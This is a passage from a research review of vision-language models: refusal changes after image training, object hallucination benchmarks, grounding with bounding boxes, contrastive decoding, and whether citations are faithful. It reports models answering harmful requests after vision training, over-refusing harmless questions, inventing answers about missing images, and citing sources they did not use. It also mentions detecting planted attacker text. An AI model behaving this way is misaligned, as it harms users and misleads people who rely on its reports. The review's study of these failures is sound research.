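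Another way to test the grounding claim is to train a vision-language model to rely more on the image. If stronger grounding in images made text more truthful, scores on TruthfulQA should rise. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) reports almost no change. LLaVA-1.5 13B went from 45.86% to 46.01%, and ShareGPT4V 7B from 46.53% to 46.42%. *Staying VIGILant* (2026), which strengthened grounding differently, found changes of less than 0.2 points on MMLU and a mathematics benchmark, within the normal variation between training runs. These methods improved the models' use of images without harming their text, but the results show no sign that the improvement carries over to factual questions.

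### Effects on refusals

Vision training can also make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2 Chat 7B on image data after filtering out unsafe text and pictures with automatic detectors. On text-only requests for harmful content, the share of harmful responses rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. When the requests included images, it was 96.2%.

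The model's refusal rate also fell from 68.0% to 19.6% on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill the python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. The training therefore seems to have made the model more likely to answer questions in general, including harmful ones that it should refuse.

Tu and colleagues started from the same chat model and trained it on data from the same source, LLaVA, although their procedure was not identical. The model's Ethics score rose. A model can apparently get better at questions about morality while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests, so the Ethics gains in *Sight Beyond Text* are weak evidence of safer behaviour.

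Lee and colleagues tried several remedies. Mixing safety examples into the image training cut harmful responses to 3.1% on requests with images but only to 44.8% on text-only requests. Safety training after the image training brought both rates below 1%, but the model then refused 73.2% of the harmless questions and did worse on image tasks. Averaging the parameters of a safety-trained model and one trained further on image conversations was a better compromise. The averaged model gave about as few harmful responses as the safety-trained model and lost little skill with images.

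The images themselves may not be the cause. Lee and colleagues note that earlier research found that further training often weakens a language model's refusals even without images. Separating the two causes would again require a copy of the model trained on the same text without images. Lee and colleagues' results also come from small models from 2023, and no before-and-after test of refusals in a frontier model appears to have been published.

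## Can models be made to describe only what an image shows?

Training on images seems to improve a model's text-only answers only slightly. Grounding a model's descriptions in an image is a separate goal. Most research on it concerns objects, because a program can check fairly easily whether a photograph contains an object such as a fork.

### Counting invented objects

CHAIR, a measure from 2018, uses photographs whose objects people have already labelled. A program searches the model's caption for names of objects and compares them with the labels. The main score is

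CHAIRᵢ = absent objects named / all objects named

If a caption names a table, a plate, a cup, a chair and a fork, but the photograph has no fork, the score is 1/5, or 0.2. Another version, CHAIRₛ, is the share of captions that name at least one absent object. This version penalizes long captions. If each object a model names has a 5% chance of being absent, a two-object caption contains an error about 10% of the time, and an eight-object one about 34%.

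The original CHAIR covers only the 80 kinds of object that annotators labelled in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, so it does not count an invented lighthouse, or a green apple described as red, as an error. A model can also improve its score by writing less, since the caption "a table" is less likely to include an invented object than a full description of the meal on it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) therefore recommends reporting a caption's length and correct content alongside its CHAIR score.

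POPE, a benchmark from 2023, asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Some questions are about absent objects. POPE selects some of these objects at random, some because they are common in the whole collection, and some because they often appear with objects that are in the photograph. The fork question is a hard case of the last kind if the photograph shows a plate but no fork. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

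Yes/no questions are easy to grade, but they test a different skill from free description. A yes/no question names the object to check for. In a free description, the model chooses what to mention, and nothing prompts it to check that each object is there. A model might answer "no" when asked whether an image shows a fork and still mention a fork in its caption. Its score on yes/no questions also depends on how readily it answers "yes". If half the questions are about absent objects, a model that always answers "yes" scores 50% regardless of what the images show.

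The two kinds of test can give opposite results on whether a method reduces hallucination. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several decoding methods, which are ways of choosing each next token, on the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5. One method, VCD, got fewer POPE questions right than a standard method on all three sets, for example 81.75% against 86.66% when the absent objects were random. But in free captions, 15.1% of the objects VCD named were absent, compared with 16.2% for the standard method, though VCD also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there.

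### When the language prior wins

The main cause of invented details appears to be the language prior, which can outweigh the image even when the image is clear. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar things to break the usual pattern, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and asked leading models of the time to count. Average accuracy across seven kinds of picture, including animals, logos and chess boards, was 17.05%. Removing the background raised it by 21.09 percentage points, so some of the errors arose because the surroundings cued the usual number. Accuracy also rose to around 40% as the models reasoned for longer, but fell when they reasoned for longer still.

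Another way to expose the prior is to remove the image. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PostAlign*, collected descriptions of 500 MSCOCO photographs and found hallucinations in 74.2% of them. When they reran the model without the photographs, hallucinations persisted in 89.2% of those cases. In one example, the photograph showed a vase. The probability of "vase" was high in the model's earlier layers but fell sharply after the 25th, and "bottle" overtook it. The model seems to have identified the right object at first, then replaced it with a more common word.

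Several tests from 2026 ask a question about an image without providing it, so the only correct response is to say that it is missing. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses "mirage" for an answer that describes visual content anyway. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) gave nine openly available models blank images in place of the originals. The models declined to answer in 47.8% of 9,000 trials. In 28.1%, their internal states registered that the image was abnormal and their answers depended on it, but they still made up an answer. Size alone did not prevent this, since in the older Qwen2.5-VL family the largest model did it more often than the smallest (40.1% against 25.5%). Models in the Qwen3-VL family declined in 93% to 98% of trials, whereas Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72%.

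However, a good result on blank images does not carry over to other tests. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) gave models questions with no image, and Qwen3-VL-32B never refused to answer. Gemma 4 31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added an "unknown" option to its questions. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time when noise covered most of the image and never when the image was missing. Models may be able to detect a blank or noisy image, while a question without an image looks like an ordinary text question. Training a model to detect blank images could therefore do little to stop it from guessing in general.

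Guessing also raises scores on many benchmarks. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave five commercial and open models 4,751 image questions without the images, and 2,190 were answered correctly by at least one model. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, which become more likely when five models try each question. Still, a correct answer on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the model used the image. *Seeing without Looking* tested this more directly by asking six models whether an image contained an object that had been replaced with a different one. The models still answered "yes" to between 27% and 63% of these questions.

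### Does the image matter less as the text gets longer?

As a description grows, the model has more of its own words to draw on, and the image may lose influence. In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in LLaVA, whose captions contained few invented objects near the start and more later.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect with a method they call SAFE. They ran each model along two paths, one with the image and one with the image's vectors set to zero, and compared the probabilities of each token:

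Δ = log P(token | image and text) − log P(token | text alone)

If Δ is zero, the image made no difference to that token's probability. For LLaVA, Δ averaged 0.39 in the first half of a description and 0.07 in the second. Δ is on a logarithmic scale, so these averages mean that the image made a typical token about 1.5 times as probable in the first half, but only about 1.07 times as probable in the second. For Shikra, another small model, average Δ fell from 1.13 to 0.41. These averages come from 30 photographs.

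A falling Δ is not always a problem. Once a caption contains "peanut bu", anyone can finish the word without looking at the picture. A description that has already mentioned a stove and a sink contains most of what the model needs to write "kitchen". In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this by cutting off a model's access to the image partway through an answer. Accuracy dropped if they did so before the model had expressed the attribute in question. They conclude that a model's dependence on the image follows from what information it still needs and what it has already taken in, and that position in the text alone does not explain it.

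Δ is also poor at detecting individual mistakes. On 50 photographs, it was lower for a randomly chosen invented object than for a randomly chosen correct token about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probability of the token, the simplest measure of a model's confidence, did worse than chance. So the decline is real on average in these two models, but it explains only a small part of which words are false.

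### Training a model to point

If a model had to show where each object is, it might stop naming objects that aren't there. Developers train models to locate objects with bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the objects. The model can write a box as four numbers, such as [0.10, 0.05, 0.64, 1.00], that give two opposite corners as fractions of the image's width and height.

Two exercises are common. In region naming, which researchers call "referring expressions", the model gets a description such as "the dog on the left" and writes the box around that object, or gets the box and writes the description. In grounded captioning, it writes a caption with a box after each object it mentions. Both require the model to connect words with particular parts of the image, while an ordinary caption only has to fit the image as a whole.

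### Subtracting the language prior

Contrastive decoding leaves the model as it is and changes how software picks the next token. The model runs on the real image and again on a degraded copy, for example one covered in noise. The degraded run shows what the model would write mostly from habit. Software then combines the two sets of logits, which are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

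combined score = (1 + a) × logit given the image − a × logit given the degraded image

The number a sets the strength of the correction. Take the Zelmarin label from earlier, on which a blurred 3 could pass for an 8 and the language prior favours 8. With a = 1, the scores might be:

| Digit | Logit given the photograph | Logit given the degraded copy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
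| 3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.1 |

The photograph raises the logit for 3 a lot but doesn't raise the logit for 8. If these are the only two candidates, the subtraction raises the probability of 3 from 45% to 75%, and the model gives the correct dose. But if the photograph holds no usable trace of the digit, both runs produce the same logits, so the subtraction has no effect and the model still answers 8.

The correction can also favor an unlikely word. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.001 given the image and one in a million given the degraded copy. With a = 1, it scores higher than a word with probabilities of 0.6 given the image and 0.5 given the copy. Designers therefore usually restrict the choice to words that are already likely under the model, as Huang explains.

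Favero and colleagues use the same formula but compare the image with no image at all, and they make a grow with the length of the text:

a = e^(λt) − 1

Here t is the number of tokens so far, and λ sets how fast the image's influence on the model is assumed to fade. With λ = 0.02, a is 0.22 at the tenth token and 6.4 at the hundredth. The method switches the correction off whenever the model gives its next token a very high probability, because otherwise the correction would penalize obvious words such as "of". On LLaVA 13B, the method cut the percentage of invented objects in captions by a quarter.

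SAFE takes a related approach and lowers the scores of tokens with a small Δ. Its results depend heavily on the test. On MMHal-Bench, where a GPT model grades free answers to 96 questions, 44% of SAFE's answers contained hallucinations, compared with 74% to 83% for the other methods. But SAFE barely reduced hallucinations in LLaVA's captions, from 16.2 hallucinated tokens per 100 with standard decoding to 16.0. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the GPT model may grade SAFE's answers more favourably because they are cautious, and they advise against relying on MMHal-Bench alone. SAFE also takes about twice as much computation as comparable methods.

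### Training on better and worse descriptions

Preference training changes the model itself. A person might take the caption "a plate with a fork beside it", see that the fork is really a spoon, and correct it. The corrected caption and the original then form a pair, and training makes the model favour the better one. A common method, direct preference optimization, compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training:

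margin = log [P_new(better) / P_old(better)] − log [P_new(worse) / P_old(worse)]

Training increases this margin. The two captions differ in only one word, so the model gets a precise signal about what was wrong, which a score for the whole caption would not provide.

Human corrections cost money, so Favero and colleagues generated pairs of captions automatically. They used captions from contrastive decoding as the better examples and captions the model wrote without the image as the worse ones. This increased the reduction in invented objects from 25% to 28%, a small gain for a method that requires access to the model's parameters. Automatic pairs can also contain the model's mistakes, since a "better" caption may still mention a fork that isn't in the image.

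### Cropping and zooming

Some systems let a model crop or enlarge part of an image while it reasons. This helps if the original file contains the detail but the model received a shrunken copy. In the aerial photograph from earlier, a car 20 pixels wide reaches Claude at about 6 pixels. If the model first crops a section 2,000 pixels wide, the section fits within the size limit and the car keeps its full 20 pixels. Cropping can also remove misleading surroundings, and Vo and colleagues' result with plain backgrounds suggests that this could help. Cropping can't help with the Zelmarin label, because the 3 is blurred in the photograph itself.

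The model also has to examine the right part of the image and base its answer on what is there. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested models on photographs from which an essential part of something had been erased. Models that could identify the part in the original often reported it as clearly visible in the edited version. The benchmark also gave some models tools for cropping and adjusting contrast. The paper cites earlier evidence that extended reasoning can make performance worse, because the model relies less on the image and more on prior knowledge. A close-up of the empty space does little good if the model still answers from prior knowledge.

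### The 2024 test of box training

Developers of several models claimed, mostly based on yes/no tests, that training with bounding boxes reduced hallucination. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, tested this claim on free-form captions. They trained four versions of a vision-language model on each of three language models, Llama-3 8B, Phi-3-mini and Vicuna 7B. The versions differed only in their training with boxes, which covered region naming, grounded captioning, both or neither.

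They suspected that CHAIR made models look better than they are because it tests them on photographs from MSCOCO, a collection that most vision-language models train on. So they added 5,386 photographs from Objects365, a collection with 365 kinds of labelled object. They also changed CHAIR to match phrases by meaning instead of exact wording. The table shows the percentage of named objects that were absent from the Objects365 photographs. Short captions had about 10 words and long ones about 95.

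| Model | Short captions, no boxes | Short captions, both exercises | Long captions, no boxes | Long captions, both exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 30.8 | 26.4 |
| Phi-3 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 27.2 | 27.7 |
| Vicuna | 12.4 | 12.6 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Vicuna with a different projector | 15.8 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 35.1 |

Averaged over the four rows, training with boxes lowered the share of captioned objects that were not in the image by 0.4 percentage points for short captions and 0.1 for long ones. Llama-3 improved on both lengths, but the version of Vicuna with a different projector got worse on long captions by nearly as much as Llama-3 improved. On MSCOCO, where only 3% to 5% of the objects in short captions were absent from the image, no model changed by more than half a point. A second measure, which splits each caption into facts and has another model check them against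 the image, also showed little difference.

The models did learn to locate objects better. When Geigle and colleagues added grounded captioning to region naming, the share of objects that Vicuna located correctly rose from 62% to 74% on one test. Its rate of invented objects in short Objects365 captions fell only from 12.9% to 12.6%. If locating objects better led to fewer inventions, a gain of this size should have lowered that rate more.

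Results on POPE were more mixed. Region naming raised Llama-3's accuracy from 75.8% to 79.9% on the MSCOCO questions about objects that often appear together, but lowered it from 86.9% to 84.1% on questions about random objects. The training may simply have made the model more likely to answer "no", which helps when an absent object would be expected in the scene and hurts when the object is present. A developer who reported only the first, harder set of questions could present this as a success for grounding.

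Geigle and colleagues also told the trained models to write a bounding box for every object they mentioned. On Objects365 this lowered the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image by between 0.01 and 2.4 points. The captions became less informative, naming 0.17 to 0.37 fewer objects each, out of about 1.9. On MSCOCO the share of absent objects rose for some models and fell for others.

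Their examples suggest why boxes help so little. When the version of Vicuna trained on both exercises described a painting of a vase and oranges, it mentioned a woman who wasn't there and drew a box for her. The model predicts coordinates as text, so if it predicts a woman in a painting, it can predict a plausible place for her too. It can also place a box correctly and still misname what is inside, as it did in another picture when it called a rhino an elephant.

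Geigle and colleagues used small models and less training data than many developers do, and they acknowledge that an effect might appear at a larger scale. Their conclusion is well supported for models of this kind, and for current models it is a reason to test claims about boxes on free captions before believing them.

### Why did PostAlign find a benefit?

PostAlign appears to contradict these results. Wu, Zhang and colleagues added a grounding module to LLaVA-1.5, and accuracy on POPE rose by 3 to 4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 3.5 to 6 points for the 13-billion-parameter one. When a question mentions an object, the model produces a special location marker instead of writing coordinates as text, and a separate network built for outlining objects converts the marker into an outline and a box. If the object is absent, the model learns to produce a rejection marker.

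They also tested the parts separately on HaloQuest, a set of questions that invite hallucination. One group rests on a false premise, such as asking for the breed of a dog in a picture without a dog. The figures are percentages of answers that human graders accepted:

| Training | False premise | Hard to see | Too little information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visual grounding | 2.0 | 23.5 | 2.5 |
| Boxes and outlines | 9.9 | 33.9 | 9.9 |
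| Boxes, outlines and rejection | 33.2 | 38.3 | 31.4 |

On questions with false premises, boxes and outlines account for about 8 of the 31 points gained, and rejection for the other 23. The split is similar for questions with too little information. Boxes and outlines contributed most of the improvement only on pictures that are hard to make out. PostAlign's largest gains therefore came from training the model to recognize that an object is missing, which Geigle and colleagues' two exercises did not include. The comparison lacks a useful control, a model that learned to reject absent objects without learning to draw boxes.

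PostAlign also tried representing coordinates as ordinary text, as Geigle and colleagues had done. Region naming in this form changed the smaller model's POPE scores by one point or less, and combining it with grounded captioning added about 2 points. The two papers roughly agree about this approach.

The remaining difference comes largely from the choice of test. PostAlign reports results on yes/no questions and questions designed to mislead, while Geigle and colleagues mainly measure free captions. A question such as "What breed is the dog?" names an object the model can reject, whereas a model writing a free caption would have to reject an object it was about to name itself. Until someone tests PostAlign's captions on photographs like those in Objects365, its results support only the narrower claim that models can learn to resist misleading questions about images.

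Boxes can also be used to teach a model to locate mistakes in existing captions. For *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) had people explain what was wrong with the caption in each of about 35,000 image-caption pairs and draw a box around the relevant part of the image. The annotation cost about 30 cents per pair, or roughly $10,000 in all. After training on these examples, a model put its box in roughly the right place for 42.6% of test cases, up from 15.1%. Its written explanations improved only from 54 to 58 out of 100. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the model also made fewer mistakes of its own.

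### Radiology reports with boxes

Tying words to image regions seems most useful in medicine. In a grounded radiology report, each finding comes with a box on the scan. If a model reports a nodule in the upper right lung, the radiologist can go straight to that spot, and if the tissue there looks normal, the finding is probably a hallucination. This takes much less time than searching the whole scan.

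A model can box the right part of an image and still mislabel it, as with the rhino that was called an elephant. In radiology, a model could box a real shadow and call it a nodule when it is a blood vessel. The box would show the radiologist where to look, but recognizing the error would still take medical skill. There would also be no box for a finding the model missed, and no single region to box for a statement such as "no fluid around the lungs".

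A low hallucination rate can also be dangerous here because it can hide missed findings. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 scans show a nodule, and a model with a strong prior for healthy lungs reports "no nodule" every time. It reports no false findings, so a measure like CHAIR would give it a perfect score. It would also be right about 95% of the patients, but it would miss every one who needed treatment. A fair test would have to count missed findings, false findings and misplaced boxes separately.

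GAVEL gives some idea of how reliable such boxes are in a general-purpose model, although its pictures are not medical scans. It scores a box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. Two boxes of the same size score 0.5 if one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width. GPT-5 reached 0.5 in only 17.4% of cases and 0.3 in only 34.1%. Its written explanations scored 70 out of 100, so it could often describe a mistake it could not locate. On captions with no mistake, its explanations scored only 58, which suggests it sometimes reported errors that weren't there. In a hospital, checking these false alarms would take up the time the boxes were meant to save.

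Remedies tested on everyday photographs may not work on medical scans. Zhao and colleagues warn that SAFE's benchmark gains do not justify using it for medical diagnosis, and that its caution can suppress useful details. In a radiology report, that could mean leaving out a nodule.

### How do recent models score?

Hallucination about images remains common in the strongest models with published scores. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared models on several kinds of error. The rates, in percent, include:

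| Model | All questions | Whether an object exists | Relations between objects | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.0 | 14.0 | 31.5 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7 | 14.5 | 28.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.8 | 23.0 | 35.5 | 88.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2 | 22.0 | 37.0 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 29.8 | 9.5 | 27.0 | 88.0 |

Newer models were hardly better than older ones from the same company. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, made fewer errors overall than both Gemini models, and the fewest of all five models about whether an object exists. General ability has grown quickly over these generations, but evidently this growth does not reduce image hallucination at the same pace.

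The task is harder when a model is given several images at once. On the *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.4% of questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 63.1%. The average over 29 models was 36.1%.

All of these models have successors, and scores for the newest ones are scarce. Vohra and Xu partly fill this gap with tests of newer models, in which Claude models rarely gave confident wrong answers about details that a photograph had lost, while Gemini models often did. Developers have apparently found ways to make a model avoid confident guesses about details it can't see, but no method tested so far stops it from inventing objects in a free description.

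## How are outputs traced to sources, and are the traces faithful?

A citation tells the user which part of a document to check, as a bounding box does for an image. The model that drew a box around a woman who wasn't in the painting produced the coordinates as text, and language models usually produce citations the same way. So a citation can be wrong in several ways. The source may not exist (a reference failure), or it may exist but not support the claim (a content failure). It may also support the claim even though the model never used it, which a reader can't discover by opening the source.

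### When does a source support a statement?

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned the "according to this source" test into a formal standard. A statement is "attributable to identified sources" if the system provides the sources with it and an ordinary reader would agree that the statement holds according to those sources.

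The statement has to make sense on its own. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, the system might reply "He was 25 years old," so the claim to check is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports this claim, although the reader has to subtract the dates. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are harder to judge because readers differ in their background knowledge. They also leave aside whether the source is correct and suggest measuring its quality separately.

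*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) bases two scores on this standard. Citation recall is the share of statements supported by their cited passages taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to a supported statement. A citation counts against precision if its statement is unsupported, or if its passage does not support the statement by itself but the other cited passages together do.

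For example, suppose a system writes three sentences about Zelmarin, the invented medicine from earlier, and cites three passages of the leaflet:

| Sentence | Passages cited | Supported? | Relevant citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults can take up to 3 tablets in 24 hours. | Dosage | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Avoid grapefruit juice. | Interactions, storage | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It is safe during pregnancy. | Storage | No | 0 of 1 |

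Two of the three sentences have support, so recall is 67%. Two of the four citations are relevant, so precision is 50%.

A program can compute both scores by using a second language model to check whether the cited text implies the statement. The second model's decisions matched those of human raters 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision, but it cannot detect partial support. The scores also don't measure whether the answer is useful. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the first passage it retrieved and citing it, so they also measure the answer's correctness and fluency.

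### Citing while writing

Many systems instruct the model to cite as it writes. They number the retrieved passages in the prompt and tell the model to add the number of a supporting passage after each statement. The model generates these numbers like any other tokens, so nothing ensures that the cited passage is the one that influenced the statement.

When Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT five 100-word Wikipedia passages, it reached 73.6% citation recall and 72.5% citation precision on ambiguous factual questions. On "why" and "how" questions from a Reddit forum, with passages from the wider web, both scores were about 50%. GPT-4 had higher precision but lower recall on the factual questions. These models date from 2023, and the next section covers the error rates of newer search tools.

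One method for improving citations generated four answers and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. In a sample that people also rated, automatic recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but human-judged recall rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. About half of the apparent gain was real, and the rest came from choosing answers that the automatic judge happened to overrate.

Citation markers may be part of the problem. A number in brackets can refer to any document, so before training on citations a model has little reason to connect it with a particular passage. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced each marker's vector with the average of the vectors for the words in the passage it cites. During training, one component learns when to cite, and another compares the model's current state with each passage's average vector and picks the most similar passage. They report citation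 scores 5.8% higher on average than the best earlier method's. However, a passage's similarity to the sentence does not show that the model got the information from it.

### Finding a source afterwards

A system can also write the answer first and then search for a passage that matches each sentence. Gao and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT answering from memory. On the ambiguous factual questions, its answers were almost as accurate as those it wrote with passages provided (38.3% of the expected short answers against 40.4%), but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. On the Reddit questions, the answers from memory were more accurate (18.6% of the expected claims against 12.0%), but citation recall was only 15.5%. Many of the statements were correct but worded differently from any retrieved passage, which made it hard to match them to a source.

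The outcome is different if the model has already seen the passages. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares the citations large models wrote with their answers to those a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, later added to the same answers from scratch. For the answers by Llama-3.1-70B, the large model's own citations had 61.4% recall and 58.1% precision, while the smaller model's had 54.8% recall and 65.9% precision. The smaller model left more statements without support but made fewer irrelevant citations. Adding citations later therefore need not make them worse overall, provided that the answer was based on documents the system can search.

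A more elaborate search can find sources for sentences that other people wrote. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) removed one citation from each of 130 excerpts from computer science papers and had an AI agent find the missing paper. The agent could read the text around each excerpt and search the titles, abstracts and full text of other papers. Using DeepSeek-R1, it found the original paper for 68.1% of the excerpts, compared with 69.2% for people. The agent's score underestimates how often its suggestions were useful, since more than one paper can support a sentence. But on a small set of biomedical excerpts, with a different model, it found only 28.3% of the original papers.

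Choi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a judge of citations made by human authors. It accepted no wrong citations, but it recognized only 17% of the correct ones when it had just the abstracts, and 36% when it had the full text. An automatic judge like this would therefore wrongly report many content failures in specialized writing.

### Training with human ratings of quotations

Developers can also train a model to find evidence that people accept. For *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI hired contractors to demonstrate how to answer questions with a text-only web browser and to compare pairs of answers. It trained versions of GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations. These models could search, open pages and save quotations, which they then used to write their answers. OpenAI trained a second model on the comparisons to predict which answers people would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each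 question and gave the user the one this second model rated highest.

On questions from the same Reddit forum, people preferred the system's answers to the contractors' 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, 75% of the system's answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative.

*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supported each answer with an exact quotation from retrieved documents. As the model wrote the quotation, software allowed only tokens that continued a passage in those documents, so the model could not make one up. Raters found the answer both plausible and supported by its quotation for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of Reddit questions.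 When the model declined to answer the third of the questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90% and 80% of the remaining questions.

Exact quotation prevents invented quotes and the ratings reduce content failures, but the model can still quote something false or misleading. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's advertising. Raters judge only the answer and its evidence, so a model could earn their approval by recalling an answer and then looking for a quotation that fits.

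### Removing passages to see which ones mattered

Another approach ignores what the model cites and measures which passages changed its answer. If a sentence in the prompt led the model to a statement, removing that sentence should make the statement less probable. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this idea into a method with four steps:

1. Split the documents in the prompt into sentences.
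2. Remove a random selection of sentences, and compute how probable the original answer is without them. Repeat this a few dozen times with different selections.
3. Convert each probability p into a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences remain. Each sentence's weight is its score.

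Suppose the Zelmarin leaflet consists of four sentences:

- A: The tablets are white.
- B: Take one tablet every eight hours.
- C: Do not take more than 3 tablets in 24 hours.
- D: Store below 25 °C.

The model's answer is "The maximum is 3 tablets a day." Six runs might give:

| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.98 | 4 |
| A, C | 0.88 | 2 |
| C, D | 0.88 | 2 |
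| A, B | 0.50 | 0 |
| B, D | 0.50 | 0 |
| A, D | 0.12 | −2 |

One linear formula fits all six rows, where each letter is 1 if the sentence remains and 0 if it doesn't:

logit = −2 + 0 × A + 2 × B + 4 × C + 0 × D

Sentence C contributed most to the answer. Sentence B also contributed, since three eight-hour intervals make a day. The −2 means that without the leaflet, the model would still have had about a 12% chance of giving this answer, from memory or by guessing.

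Because real results don't fit a formula exactly, the method uses LASSO, a kind of regression that keeps prediction error small while pushing unimportant weights to zero. LASSO suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough for a good fit.

If the leaflet gives the limit twice, removing random groups of sentences works better than removing one sentence at a time. The model can answer correctly from either copy, so removing only one changes little and a one-at-a-time test would score both near zero. Random groups sometimes include both copies, and removing them together shows that they matter. But a linear formula still adds their effects together, so it can't represent that one copy is enough.

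Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, it matched or beat the alternatives, including one that uses the model's attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on earlier ones. The attention-based alternative did almost as well for Llama but poorly for Phi. When an attacker had planted text in a document to control the answer, the method ranked that text as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

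A high score means that a sentence influenced the answer, but the sentence may not support it. If a model misreads sentence C and tells the patient to take 3 tablets at once, the method gives sentence C a high score, although the sentence does not support that advice. The score helps a developer find the misreading but would mislead a user who took it for a citation. The method also needs dozens of extra runs for each answer and access to the model's token probabilities, so it suits developers better than ordinary users.

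### Did the model use the source it cites?

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) applied this distinction between support and cause to a model's own citations. They call a citation faithful if the source is among the retrieved documents, supports the statement and causally affected it. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that sentence. The citation is faithful if the model relied on the document. If the model answered from memory and then looked for a document that matched, the citation is a post-rationalisation, even though the user sees the same text.

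Whether an answer came from the cited source or from the model's memory hardly matters to someone who only wants to check that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It matters more when sources disagree, because a model trained on text that calls a drug effective can cite the one favourable trial without having weighed the others. It also matters when an operator removes an outdated leaflet and expects the answers to change, since an answer that came from memory will stay the same.

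To detect post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to cite documents. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of documents it had not cited for those phrases, and asked again. A phrase added out of context is not a good reason to cite a document, but the model now cited 57% of the relevant documents and 12% of the random ones.

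The 57% measures how often a planted phrase led to a citation. It is not the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful, although readers could easily get that impression from the paper's abstract. Cohere's prompt also made the model choose its documents first, write the answer without citations and then write it again with them. Adding the citations in a separate step may have made the model more likely to attach them to matching words.

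In September 2026, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

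The control measures how often the model cites the same document without the planted words. The rate is zero by design for relevant documents that the model had not cited, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt. It is 100% for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan found that the model cited 79% to 90% of these already-cited documents after planting, which is below the control rate and so doesn't show that planting increased citations. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for documents of this kind but had no control, so that figure is hard to interpret.

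Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded the agents when an automatic check found their final answers correct. The table shows how often the citation moved to a relevant document that the model had not cited for the statement before, in percent:

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
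|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
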